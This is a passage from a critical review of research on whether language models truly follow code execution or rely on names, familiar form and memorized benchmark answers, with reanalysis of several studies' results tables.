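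The results for summaries support the same conclusion. After renaming, GPT-4o's score on whole classes fell by almost 29 points, and the other three models lost between 11 and 20. On contest solutions, the average loss was only about 3 points. In output prediction, by contrast, losses were larger on contest solutions than on classes, even though the very short variable names in the contest solutions contained little descriptive information.

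### Names as keys to remembered answers

Contest code also differs from ordinary code in that its problems, solutions and example outputs are widely published online. The function name `makeSmallestPalindrome`, from one of the LiveCodeBench examples, identifies a particular problem, while a variable name like `n` does not. A model that has seen this problem in training might recall the published output instead of working it out.

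To test for this, Le and colleagues had GPT-4o write new inputs for which each program's correct output differed from the one in the benchmark. They left out programs with few possible outputs, such as those that return true or false, because a model could easily match the old output by chance. They counted how often a model gave the old output for the new input.

On the contest solutions, GPT-4o returned an old output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with ambiguous names and twice with misleading ones. Llama 4 Maverick's counts were 9, 5 and 3, and DeepSeek V3 never did it. On the classes with their original names, DeepSeek V3 returned an old output twice and GPT-4o did so once, but neither did after renaming.

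The counts are so small that only the largest gap, 13 against 2, is clear. If the counts were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and one as large as 13 against 5 about 10% of the time. Neither of Llama's differences is convincing alone. The evidence may be stronger than this suggests, because the same programs appear under each set of names, but checking this would require the results for each program, not just the totals.

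Le and colleagues point out that a model is very unlikely to produce the old output by chance. But it could do so by mistake, without remembering anything, for example by overlooking a single changed number in the new input. Such mistakes should be at least as common when the names are confusing, yet GPT-4o returned the old output less often in that case. This decline is the best evidence in the experiment that names sometimes help a model retrieve a stored answer, and that changing them makes the answer harder to retrieve.

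It is much weaker evidence that memory accounts for the models' accuracy. With misleading names, GPT-4o almost stopped returning old outputs, yet its accuracy on the original inputs barely changed, from 82.9% to 82.3%. Either it could work out most of the remembered answers anyway, or memory had contributed little. DeepSeek V3 had shown no sign of remembering outputs on the contest solutions, but it still lost 7.5 points on them when the names were ambiguous. Something else must have caused that loss, probably confusion between similar names.

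The researchers released the renamed classes as a benchmark, ClassEval-Obf, meant to measure how well models follow execution without familiar names. They report that most of the drops from the original classes are between 3 and 7 points, but only 6 of the 16 comparisons in their results fall in that range. Six drops are smaller than 2 points, three are larger than 7, and one model did better after a renaming. The largest drop is DeepSeek V3's 20.7 points under ambiguous names. The researchers present the generally small drops as a sign that the benchmark limits the leakage of answers through names, but small drops might equally mean that models depended little on names in these classes. They write in the abstract that current benchmarks reward memorized naming patterns, but the results table better fits their milder conclusion that performance on behaviour is "largely invariant except where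 names are semantically active".

*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) tests whether misleading names shift a model's outputs toward the answers they suggest, because accuracy alone can't show whether a false name changed the model's interpretation of the code. In the renamed version of `count_even`, where the counter is called `largest`, a model that relied on the name would answer 8, while one that miscounted might answer 2 or 4. A rise in answers like 8 would be much better evidence of reliance on names than a rise in errors of all kinds.

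### Right answers with wrong explanations

A model can also predict an unedited program's output correctly through flawed reasoning. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, examined models' explanations as well as their predictions. They used 479 LiveCodeBench programs and 800 short functions from CruxEval, a benchmark whose programs were generated by Code Llama. The six models in the first version of their study had at most 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a consumer graphics card. When a model answered wrongly, a script reported the error and prompted it again, for up to five rounds. SemCoder and Mistral got only one attempt because they could not handle a longer exchange.

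The researchers read the explanations behind the correct LiveCodeBench answers and judged whether each was sound. For Llama 3.2, a general model with 3 billion parameters, 61% of the correct answers rested on flawed reasoning. It predicted 41% of the outputs correctly, so it gave a right answer with a wrong explanation for about a quarter of all programs. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning was 50% for Mistral and 42% for GraniteCode, but only 16% for SemCoder, which its developers had trained to describe execution step by step, and 13% for Qwen2.5-Coder.

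Some of these judgments look lenient. One example printed as sound reasoning after feedback concerns a function that counts the whole numbers covered by the ranges 1–3 and 5–8. Llama 3.2 lists 1 and 2 for the first range, leaving out 3, and four numbers for the second, but still gives the correct total of 7. In another example, GraniteCode has to say whether "a" is the acronym of "an" and "apple". It first answers true. Told that this is wrong, it answers false and explains that the first letters of the two words are "an", when they are actually "aa". The feedback had already revealed the answer, since the only alternative to true was false. If such cases count as sound, the real share of flawed explanations may be higher than 61%.

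However, a flawed explanation doesn't always mean that the prediction came from flawed reasoning. In both of these examples, the model states its answer and then explains it. A transformer can draw only on earlier tokens, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. The explanation may poorly describe a computation that worked, or it may justify a guess. In the printed examples, SemCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, which had the lowest shares of flawed explanations, work through the program before answering. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from whether they answer first.

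Lucky answers matter for invariance because they are the most likely to change after a trivial edit. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska show this with a function that builds a set of numbers in a variable called `arr` and returns their sum. SemCoder predicted the function's output correctly on the first try, and Qwen2.5-Coder did so after feedback. When the researchers renamed `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, both models got it wrong.

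### When structure changes

Renaming was one of five semantics-preserving edits in the study. The others change the structure of the code. They mirror a comparison, so that `n % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == n % 2`; swap the "if" and "else" branches and negate the condition; turn a for loop into a while loop; or unroll a loop, which means taking its last one or two passes out and running them separately afterwards. (CodeCrash, another benchmark from 2025, also adds misleading comments and useless code.)

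A revised version of the study adds Qwen3-Coder, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and reports that even the best models lose up to 70 percentage points after such edits. The table below shows its LiveCodeBench results for the original programs and for the two edits whose effects differ most. The last column is the rate after unrolling divided by the original rate, calculated from the published percentages.

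| Model | Original (%) | Variable renamed (%) | Loop unrolled (%) | Unrolled ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 32.6 | 38.2 | 10.4 | 0.32 |
| CodeGemma | 33.2 | 38.0 | 10.9 | 0.33 |
| GraniteCode | 34.9 | 38.8 | 8.4 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6 | 46.8 | 9.4 | 0.24 |
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 62.4 | 15.2 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5 | 54.7 | 15.4 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6 | 76.6 | 18.4 | 0.29 |
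| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 29.0 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 29.6 | 0.30 |

In the last column, every model from Llama 3.2 to Gemini 3 keeps between 24% and 33% of its original rate after unrolling. The range on CruxEval is similar, at 25% to 32%. This uniformity is suspicious, because if unrolling made programs harder to follow, a model that solves nearly everything should keep more of its rate than one that solves a third.

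The collapse on loop unrolling may mostly reflect how many programs contain a loop that the script could unroll. The percentages refer to distinct programs in the benchmark. If about 30% of them have such a loop, and the researchers divided by the total number of programs, a perfect model would score about 30%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 score 29.0% and 29.6%. The smaller drops for the other structural edits would have the same problem, since not every program has a for loop or an "else" branch.

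The gains from renaming probably have a similar cause. Nearly every program has a variable to rename, and the researchers created up to two edited versions of each program. If they counted a program as solved when a model got either version right, most models had two chances after the edit and only one before it. That would raise Qwen2.5-Coder from 62.6% to 76.6% even if random names didn't help it. Neither explanation accounts for Gemini 3's fall to 68.1%. It may be a real weakness, or some of its answers may have failed for technical reasons. Technical failures are more plausible given that a 3-billion-parameter model shows no such fall.

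Comparing each edited program with its own original would settle most of this, and another of the study's measures comes closer to doing so. For 36.5% of the LiveCodeBench programs, SemCoder failed on the original but succeeded on at least one edited version. These changes probably come from the edits, because the first version of the study ran SemCoder at temperature zero, where it should give nearly the same answer whenever the prompt is the same. With five kinds of edit and up to two versions of each, the model had as many as ten more chances to be right, so we can infer little from the 36.5% about the effect of any single edit. But it does show that SemCoder's predictions for many programs depended on how the code was written. The figure for GPT-5.2 was only 2.7%, and it had to be low because GPT-5.2 failed on so few of the originals.

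### The same programs read by people

People also use names when they read code, so a model's difficulty with bad names doesn't necessarily show that its understanding is shallower than theirs. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compares models with students on 20 output-prediction tasks. The tasks and the students' results come from an earlier study, *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026).

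In that experiment, 50 computer science undergraduates had 75 minutes to answer 12 questions each on paper, without computer tools. The programs were ten Python and ten JavaScript functions of fewer than 15 lines. Each question showed one of five versions of a program: the original, one with uninformative names, one with misleading names, one with a disguised structure, or one with both uninformative names and a disguised structure. Obfuscation means rewriting a program to make it hard to read without changing its behaviour. One common method, control-flow flattening, cuts the code into blocks and puts them inside a loop, where a number determines which block runs next. The statements still run in the same order, but readers can no longer see that order from the layout of the code.

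The misleading names came from real functions in another collection and were related in subject. In one example, a function that adds up earlier terms of a sequence became `smoothArea`, and its argument `n` became `_lastNSecs`. In the four other versions, including the supposed original, the function had the neutral name `myFunct`. Only the misleading version gave the function a false name, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that name from the effect of the false variable names.

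Le, Nguyen and Nguyen tested seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each version.

| Reader | Original | Uninformative names | Misleading names | Disguised structure | Names and structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 19.8 |
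| CodeLlama-7B | 12.4 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 31.1 |
| Students classed as experts | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 40.0 | 37.5 |

The two strongest models, both trained to reason at length before answering, lost almost nothing when names became uninformative but 11 to 12 points when they became misleading. We would expect this pattern if the names' false meanings did the harm. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick showed the opposite pattern on the contest solutions. The models here are far smaller, which may partly explain the difference. Disguising the structure also hurt the two strongest models. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) also reports that obfuscation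 lowered accuracy in output prediction on two sets of Java programs.

Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy falls by only 0.2 points under misleading names, but this is a floor effect, since the model was right only 5.2% of the time to begin with. As a share of initial accuracy, the loss from misleading names is 19% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 24% for SmolLM3-3B, 23% for CodeLlama-7B and 21% for Llama-3.1-8B, so by this measure the weaker models no longer look much more robust than the stronger ones. The weakest models gave so few correct answers that neither measure is very informative for them.

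The floor may have little to do with reading code. Each model's figures are averages over 25 passes through the tasks with various prompts, including some that forbade long reasoning or cut it off after 50 tokens. Phi-4-Mini got none of the 20 original programs right with the plainest prompt, but 65% with a prompt that asked for a line-by-line simulation and included one worked example. It could evidently follow many of these programs, but it didn't give a usable answer with most of the prompts. The choice of prompts also lowered the stronger models' scores, so we can't tell from the table whether they read code better or worse than the students.

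### What the students' results can bear

The students lost only 2.4 points with misleading names, much less than the best models did, but this is weak evidence that they cope better. They answered 53 of 131 questions correctly with the original code and 46 of 121 with misleading names. A 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about 10, and would be wider if it accounted for each student answering several questions. The students' true loss could therefore be as large as the 12 points lost by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

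The experts' accuracy rose from 40.5% on the original code to 55.6% when the names were misleading, but the difference could easily be chance. The 55.6% is 15 correct answers out of 27, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 37% to 72%. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that the experts relied less on names and more on structure, and they note that no model showed a similar rise. However, these experts were undergraduates too, and the label seems to mean only that they reported at least a year's experience with the language.

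The results also differed greatly between the two languages. In JavaScript, the students' accuracy fell from 43% to 26% with misleading names, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's fell from 58% to 38%. In Python, the students' accuracy rose from 37.5% with the original names to 50% with misleading ones, while the model's fell from 70% to 65%. Nguyen, Le and colleagues think the original Python names may have encouraged hasty assumptions. But chance could account for much of the students' gain, because each group had about 60 answers and different students saw different versions.

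The difference between people and models is clearer with uninformative names, at least in JavaScript, where the students' accuracy fell from 43% to 21% while the model's stayed at 58%. People seem to have needed good names, perhaps because they have to hold a program's state in their heads, whereas a model can write down each value and look back at it.

Programmers have good reason to use names. Nguyen, Le and colleagues describe them as "beacons", familiar features that give an experienced reader a quick idea of what a piece of code does before they check the details. They also cite brain-imaging work in which programmers predicting outputs showed less activity in the relevant areas when the code contained meaningful cues. Relying on names doesn't by itself prove shallow understanding, since most competent programmers do it. The important test in output prediction is whether a reader follows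 the code when it contradicts the name.

For most versions of the code, the students' correct answers tended to come faster than their wrong ones, as they would if students either saw how the code worked or got stuck. With misleading names, correct answers took longer than wrong ones, and students who took longer were more accurate than with any other version. Nguyen, Le and colleagues infer that quick readers believed the names and slower ones traced the values, although nobody recorded what the students were doing in that time.

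The models did not slow down in the same way. In a further test on 50 programs, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen measured how much reasoning nine models wrote before a correct answer. The models wrote practically the same amount with misleading names as with uninformative ones (ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.91 to 1.12). If they had reached correct answers by detecting the conflict and rechecking the code, their reasoning would probably have been longer with misleading names, though a model that traces every line anyway would not need the extra check.

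The same test gives little evidence that misleading names generally make models confidently wrong. The researchers measured confidence by the probability a model assigned to the tokens it wrote. Compared with uninformative names, misleading ones raised the average confidence of wrong answers on 24 programs and lowered it on 26. Models did about as well when the new names were furthest in meaning from the old ones (33% correct) as when the changes were mildest (32%). Accuracy fell to 21% only when the names were far from the originals and the model's uncertainty was also concentrated on names. That group contained just 80 answers, 8 of them both wrong and unusually confident.

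## Changing a program's meaning while its form stays almost the same

The experiments on fault localization and output prediction mostly tested whether a model's answers stay the same when an edit doesn't change the code's meaning. A model can pass such tests by ignoring the details of the code. Edits that change the meaning also test whether its answers change when they should.

For example, adding dead code to `count_even` should leave the answer for [3, 4, 6, 8] at 3, but replacing `==` with `!=` in the helper should change it to 1. A model that ignores the operator passes the first test but fails the second.

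A model's wrong answer can indicate why it failed. A model that answers 3 after the change to `!=` probably relied on the code's form or on a prior expectation about what such functions do. A model that answers 2 may have accounted for the change but miscounted, which suggests weak step-by-step computation. Reliance on form is harder to distinguish from reliance on expectation, because familiar-looking code usually does the familiar thing. Separating them requires a test that explicitly states an unusual rule.

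### Both kinds of edit in one study

Nguyen and colleagues, whose robustness and sensitivity scores appeared earlier, used four edits that preserve a program's meaning and four that change it. The first four turn a for loop into a while loop, swap the "if" and "else" branches and negate the condition, rename variables, or reorder a function's parameters. The other four negate a condition, delete a condition so that the code under it always runs, replace an arithmetic operator, or delete the statement that defines a variable. Four models, including GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder, first wrote solutions to 164 short problems in Java and Python. Each model then answered questions about its own code, so a failure could not be due to unfamiliar code.

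The table averages the published scores over the four models. The scores for summaries are average similarities, and those for the other tasks are the percentage of answers that stayed exactly the same.

| Task | After harmless edits | After meaning-changing edits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, Java | 89.0 | 89.5 | −0.5 |
| Summary, Python | 91.3 | 91.0 | 0.3 |
| Function name, Java | 62.0 | 45.5 | 16.5 |
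| Function name, Python | 48.3 | 40.8 | 7.5 |
| Output, Java | 67.3 | 54.5 | 12.8 |
| Output, Python | 60.5 | 51.0 | 9.5 |

The most useful measure is the gap between how often a model changes its answer after edits that change the program's meaning and how often it does so after harmless edits. This gap is zero both for a model that never changes its answer and for one that always does. For output prediction, it is only 10 to 13 points. That somewhat understates the models' ability, since the correct output sometimes stays the same when the meaning changes. The result is still poor, because the models also changed a third or more of their predictions after harmless edits, even with the temperature set to zero.

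There is no gap for summaries, and names may be part of the reason. The researchers deleted the condition from a function called `belowZero`, so it returned true after the first bank transaction regardless of the balance. The small model phi-2 still wrote that the function returns true if the sum is below zero, which matches the unchanged name.

After the researchers replaced variable names with ones like `VAR1`, DeepSeek-Coder suggested the same function name as before for only 33% of programs (34% in Java and 32% in Python). Variable names are legitimate evidence for this task, so it would be wrong to count the other 67% as failures. The comparison also requires an exact match, so replacing one good function name with an equally good synonym counts as a changed answer.

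The rest of DeepSeek-Coder's results support this reading. In Java, 72% to 80% of its suggested names survived the other three harmless edits, so renaming did far more damage than they did. Renaming did less harm in output prediction, where variable names are not evidence about the answer. There, 62% of predictions survived renaming, and 68% to 78% survived the edits to loops and branches.

The other edits are better evidence of a failure. Reordering parameters or rewriting a loop removes no information about a function's purpose, yet DeepSeek-Coder changed 20% to 28% of its suggested names in Java and 34% to 47% in Python. MagicCoder gave one function the accurate name `isPalindromeAndSumLessThan`. After the researchers reordered the function's two parameters, MagicCoder suggested `isSymmetric`, which leaves out half of what the function does. DeepSeek-Coder's scores were similar at 1.3,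 6.7 and 33 billion parameters.

### Completing code after a flipped condition

An edit can preserve the meaning of a whole program and still change the right answer to a question about part of it. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) used such edits in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* to test ten models, including StarCoder, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, on code completion. They took a correct solution, negated an "if" condition and swapped the two branches, then cut off the program just after the condition and asked the model to write the rest. The code that belonged directly under the negated condition was now the original "else" branch.

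In their example, a function searches a triangle of numbers for the path with the largest sum. The original condition checks whether the left number is greater than the right one, and StarCoder correctly adds the left number if it is. The flipped condition checks whether the left number is less than or equal to the right one. StarCoder still generates exactly the same code, so the program chooses the smaller number.

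The researchers also swapped pairs of statements whose order doesn't matter, gave variables random names or each other's names, and renamed a variable from its second assignment onwards. For each pair of prompts, they ran both completions against tests and computed

effect = |A(edited) − A(original)|,

where A is 1 if the completed program passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't. They averaged this over the pairs in which the model succeeded at least once. The average therefore counts gains as well as losses.

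Flipping the condition changed the outcome in 16% to 25% of cases on simple problems and 26% to 33% on programming contest problems, depending on the model. Swapping independent statements changed it in only 5% to 13%. The swap is a rough control, since any effect of chance or of editing the prompt at all should appear there too. The flip's larger effect must therefore come mostly from the flip itself, or from the greater difficulty of programs that have a condition to flip.

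The models' mistakes followed the frequency of operators in StarCoder's training data, where `>` was 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered the share of correct completions by 16.9 points, but the opposite change lowered it by only 1.5. The same asymmetry appeared when `==` was replaced with `!=` (13.2 points, against 7.4 for the reverse) and `<` with `>=` (5.0 against none). A model that could not work out what a condition meant should have had trouble in both directions, so the models seem to have relied on an expectation about what code usually follows.

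Larger models were less affected by changed names. Random names affected 29% of contest problems for the smallest Llama 2 and 17% for the largest. Flipped conditions, however, affected 30% of contest problems for the smallest Llama 2 and 29% for the largest, and for the code-trained version of Llama the share rose with size from 27% to 32%. These models are now several generations old, and little can be inferred from these percentages about current ones.

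An experiment from the year before gives a more favourable picture of what such models learn. In *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023) also swapped branches, but they hid the comparison operator and had the model fill it in. Swapping the branches changes the correct operator, so a model that always predicted the most common one would never be right on both versions of a program. GraphCodeBERT, a small model trained on code, was right on both in 65% of 1,425 Java examples. When the researchers instead swapped the two sides of a comparison, so that `a > b` became `b < a`, it was right on both in 91%.

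RoBERTa, a similar model trained on ordinary text, performed as we would expect of a model that relies on form. It filled in 48% of the original operators correctly and 29% of the operators after a branch swap, but it was right on both versions of a program in under 2% of cases. GraphCodeBERT must have used something RoBERTa lacked. Memorizing the conditions does not fully explain its success, because for over half of the examples neither version of the condition occurred in its training data, and it was still right on both versions in 53% of those.

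Ahmed and colleagues also measured distances between GraphCodeBERT's internal vectors for whole programs. Swapping a program's branches and negating its condition preserves its behavior, while swapping only the branches changes its behavior but keeps more of its text. On average, programs with both changes were closer to the original than programs with only the branches swapped (7.6 against 9.1 on the same scale). The difference was modest, so form still mattered a good deal.

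The two experiments are less contradictory than they look. GraphCodeBERT reads the text on both sides of a gap, so it could see the code in both branches before choosing the operator. When the researchers showed it only the 10 tokens after the gap, its success on both versions after a branch swap fell to 31%. StarCoder and the other models in the completion test had to choose the first branch based only on the condition. GraphCodeBERT also lost about 20 points after the branch swap, and it struggled particularly with the rare operators `<=` and `>=`. Both kinds of model had learned something about how conditions relate to the code they control, and both did worse when the correct code was unusual.

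### Swapping two built-in functions

Python lets a programmer reassign built-in names. After the line `len, print = print, len`, calling `print` measures length and calling `len` prints. This line changes the meaning of any code below that uses those names, without changing its text. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 functions from GitHub and put before each a line swapping two built-ins that the function used. They gave models this line with the function's first line and description, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to the original body, which the swap had made wrong, and to the same body with the two names exchanged.

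Every model tested this way assigned a higher probability to the wrong body every time. Since accuracy was always zero, model size affected only how strongly the models preferred the wrong body. In the OPT and GPT-3 families, which were trained mainly on ordinary text, larger models had a stronger preference. The CodeGen models, trained on code, showed almost no trend with size. Of two Codex models, the larger had the weaker preference, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The paper's title therefore fits only some of the families.

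Probability measures what text is likely to come next, not whether it is correct. A model might have registered the swap and still given ordinary code a higher probability because real files are more likely to contain it. In a test that partly addresses this objection, the researchers showed chat models both versions of a program and asked them to pick the correct one. Claude models picked it 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time.

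Guessing would have given 50%, and weak computation alone should have moved the scores towards that figure. Scores this far below it mean that something led the models to choose the wrong program. The most likely cause is a very strong expectation that `len` measures length. The experiment is over three years old, and its models could not reason at length before answering. More recent experiments with altered rules, described below, are better evidence of how far this expectation persists.

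### Judging whether two programs are equivalent

A direct way to compare harmless and harmful edits is to show a model two programs and ask whether they do the same thing. In *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024) built SeqCoBench, a benchmark of such pairs. They created equivalent pairs that look different, for instance by rewriting loops, and many non-equivalent pairs that look nearly identical, for instance by replacing `+` with `-`.

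They scored each method by average precision, which is high when a method ranks equivalent pairs above the others. Random ranking would score about 42%, the share of equivalent pairs in the test set. Simple measures of text overlap scored between 48% and 55%. Most language models did no better. Code Llama scored 44% at 7 billion parameters and 47% at 34 billion, although the 13-billion version reached 71%. Two StarCoder2 models scored 34%.

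The way the researchers built the benchmark explains why text overlap does slightly better than chance. They also paired each program with five unrelated ones. With 341 programs in the test set, that makes 1,705 of the 2,555 non-equivalent pairs and leaves 850 with a small harmful edit. Suppose a method ranks purely by resemblance, with those 850 near-copies first, the 1,860 equivalent pairs next and the unrelated pairs last. Its average precision would be about

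1 − (850 / 1860) × ln(2710 / 850) ≈ 0.47.

The larger Code Llama's score is therefore what we would expect if the model relied on form. But the score jumps to 71% and then falls back as the model grows, which suggests that something else, perhaps how a model responds to the prompt, also affects these scores.

Laneve, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs*, found the opposite kind of error, in which chatbots fail to recognize that two programs are equivalent. They wrote 11 small Python programs and complicated them in ways that a compiler can undo. They copied one variable into another and used the copy, or replaced a constant such as 1 with a calculation such as `2*tmp - 1`, where `tmp` is 1. They submitted the programs to seven chatbots in early 2025, ten times each, and read the answers by hand. The chatbots made this error in about 41% of cases when the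 prompt gave no context, and in 29% when it mentioned the two kinds of change.

When a prompt also included versions with a small bug, the chatbots recognized about 93% of the buggy versions as different but only 54% of the equivalent ones as equivalent, or 68% with context. They tended to say "not equivalent" too often. A model that relied on form would make the opposite mistake and accept a buggy program because it looked like the reference.

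One of the four buggy versions of each program was the reference with a bug added, so it looked almost the same. Even if all the chatbots' misses were on that version, they caught it at least about 74% of the time. They did much better than the models whose summaries didn't change when someone negated a condition. The chatbots were newer and more capable, but their task was also easier in one respect, since they could see both programs and only had to look for a difference.

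The chatbots' mistakes on equivalent programs look more like errors in computation. Accuracy was 76% with replaced constants, 69% with copied variables and 49% with both. If the two complications caused errors independently, accuracy on the combination would be 0.76 × 0.69, or about 52%, close to the actual 49%. The researchers found that the chatbots sometimes contradicted themselves within an answer and made more mistakes when told to be brief. The chatbots also had particular trouble when the copied variable was a list. In Python, `B = A` then gives the same list a second name instead of copying it, so a chatbot has to work out whether a later change to one affects the other.

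### Stating rules that contradict habit

Researchers can test whether a model works through a program or relies on habit by telling it that familiar symbols have new meanings. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, using a small C-like language and a full set of formal rules for running it. They asked 11 models what values a program's variables would have at the end. Accuracy reached 90% under the ordinary rules, but fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the researchers altered the rules and made the programs more complex. Because the drop reflects both changes, it doesn't show how much of the loss came from habit.

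In a follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) separated the two better. In their task, Program Executability Prediction, a model receives the rules and a program and has to predict whether the program runs without error or, if it doesn't, which rule it breaks. There are five possible errors: dividing by zero, taking a remainder by zero, using an undeclared variable, and placing a "break" or a "continue" outside a loop.

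The researchers tested three versions of the language. The first kept the ordinary rules. The second swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` meant subtraction and `*` meant division. The third used unfamiliar symbols, such as a star for addition, so the model had no habitual meaning to override but still had to look up the rules. The table gives accuracy on short programs written by people (median 19 lines) and long ones generated by a script (median 786 lines), with the rules written in one of the two notations the researchers tried.

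| Model | Short: ordinary | Short: swapped | Short: new symbols | Long: ordinary | Long: swapped | Long: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 | 89 | 58 | 68 |
| Ministral 3 14B, with reasoning | 99 | 79 | 91 | 88 | 54 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with reasoning | 99 | 81 | 72 | 73 | 48 | 24 |
| Ministral 3 14B, direct answer | 90 | 75 | 32 | 65 | 37 | 24 |
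| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, direct answer | 70 | 57 | 39 | 51 | 26 | 28 |

On short programs, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B lost 1 point with new symbols and 22 with swapped ones. It could evidently find and apply an unfamiliar rule, so its expectations about the familiar symbols must have caused most of the loss with swapped ones. The pattern was weaker in the other notation, where the model lost 10 points with new symbols and 27 with swapped ones.

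A score of 77% doesn't show that the model usually followed the swapped rules. The programs are divided equally into six groups, one for each of five errors and one for programs that run correctly. Of the five errors, only division by zero involves an operator whose meaning changed. A model that ignored the new rules would therefore still be right on roughly five sixths of the programs, or 83%, and somewhat fewer if it misread which loops ran. No model scored above 81% with swapped operators, even on the short programs, so the best models may have ignored the swap nearly every time it mattered. Marinov and colleagues do report that accuracy on division by zero fell after the swap.

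The same imbalance affects the paper's observation that new symbols are usually harder than swapped ones. New symbols replace the words "break" and "continue" as well as the operators, so they affect far more of the questions. Some models that answered directly did much worse with new symbols, such as Ministral, which fell from 90% to 32%. These losses can't come from reading the symbols in their usual way, because the new symbols have no usual meaning in code. These models apparently could not look up and apply the rules without writing out the steps. Some of their success under ordinary rules must have come from already knowing what the symbols meant.

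Models had trouble with long programs even under the ordinary rules, which match what they learned in training. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's score fell from 99% to 73%, although it reasoned before answering, because it had difficulty keeping track of a long program. A few of the failures were clerical, since a model got no credit if it correctly identified a remainder by zero but gave the number of a neighbouring rule.

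In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) used examples to state the unusual rule. They asked models to write a function from a description that had two possible readings. For example, "Remove duplicates from a list" could mean keeping the numbers in their original order or sorting them. Three examples then showed which reading was right. In one prompt, [3, 1, 3, 2] should give [3, 1, 2], and in another it should give [1, 2, 3]. A model passed only if its program for each prompt was correct on new inputs.

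Across 120 such pairs, the five models' pass rates ranged from 11.1% to 65.8%. The best two, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, wrote a correct program every time when the prompt stated the rule in words, so they could implement both readings. DeepSeek-Coder followed the stated rule in only 69% and 43% of cases, so its low score reflects limited programming ability as well as a failure to follow the examples.

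The stronger models failed mostly on the second reading. With no examples, Qwen3.8-27B chose the first reading 81% of the time. When examples showed which reading was intended, it followed the first in 96% of cases and the second in 70%. It passed every time for 9 of the 20 kinds of ambiguity and never for 3 others. Random computation errors would have been spread more evenly, so this looks like a strong preference for certain conventions. The examples still had a large effect, since the model chose the second reading only 21% of the time when it was shown the same inputs without their outputs.

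The researchers turned off the Qwen3 models' option to reason before answering, so the models had to begin writing the program at once. Some of their failures may come from having no chance to check their first idea. A programmer who prefers one reading can still work through an example, see that the result is wrong and start again.

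## Where code stands in the program

Moving a function within a file usually doesn't change how the program runs, but it does affect what a transformer can compute. Because of causal masking, the model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so its internal states depend on the order of functions and the distance between them.

Suppose a prompt contains the two functions from the running example, followed by a question about `count_even`. The table lists the text that can affect the model's states at each place in the prompt.

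| Place | `is_even` comes first | `is_even` comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Text above both functions | Only that text | Only that text |
| Inside `is_even` | The text above and `is_even` so far | The text above, all of `count_even`, and `is_even` so far |
| Inside `count_even` | The text above, all of `is_even`, and `count_even` so far | The text above and `count_even` so far |
| The question and answer | Everything | Everything |

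The model's states for the text above both functions are identical in the two files. Its states inside the functions can differ, and so can its states for the question and answer, which depend on the states inside the functions.

The difference matters most at the call `is_even(n)`. When the helper comes last, the model has only its name to go on at the call, so if the helper actually contains `!=`, none of the model's internal states over `count_even` can reflect that. The model can still combine the call with the definition later, but it has only a fixed number of layers to do so before it must produce the next token. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more passes through those layers.

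### Calling a function defined further down

For *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs*, Assogba and Ren (2024) wrote small Python functions with random names. One function returns a random string, and another calls it. A model had to complete a statement giving the calling function's result, without writing any reasoning first. They scattered the functions through up to 8,000 tokens of irrelevant code. For each set of positions, they tried the functions in every order, so the positions themselves can't explain a difference between orders.

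All eight models did worse in most conditions when a function called one defined later. The largest drops were 44.9% for StarCoderBase-7B, 19.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 12.3% for GPT-4o. The exceptions were mainly chains of three functions, where one such call sometimes helped. Ordinary code should be easier, because a name like `is_even` usually indicates what the function does. Like the order of the definitions, comments don't affect execution, but adding comments that stated which functions depend on which improved accuracy up to threefold.

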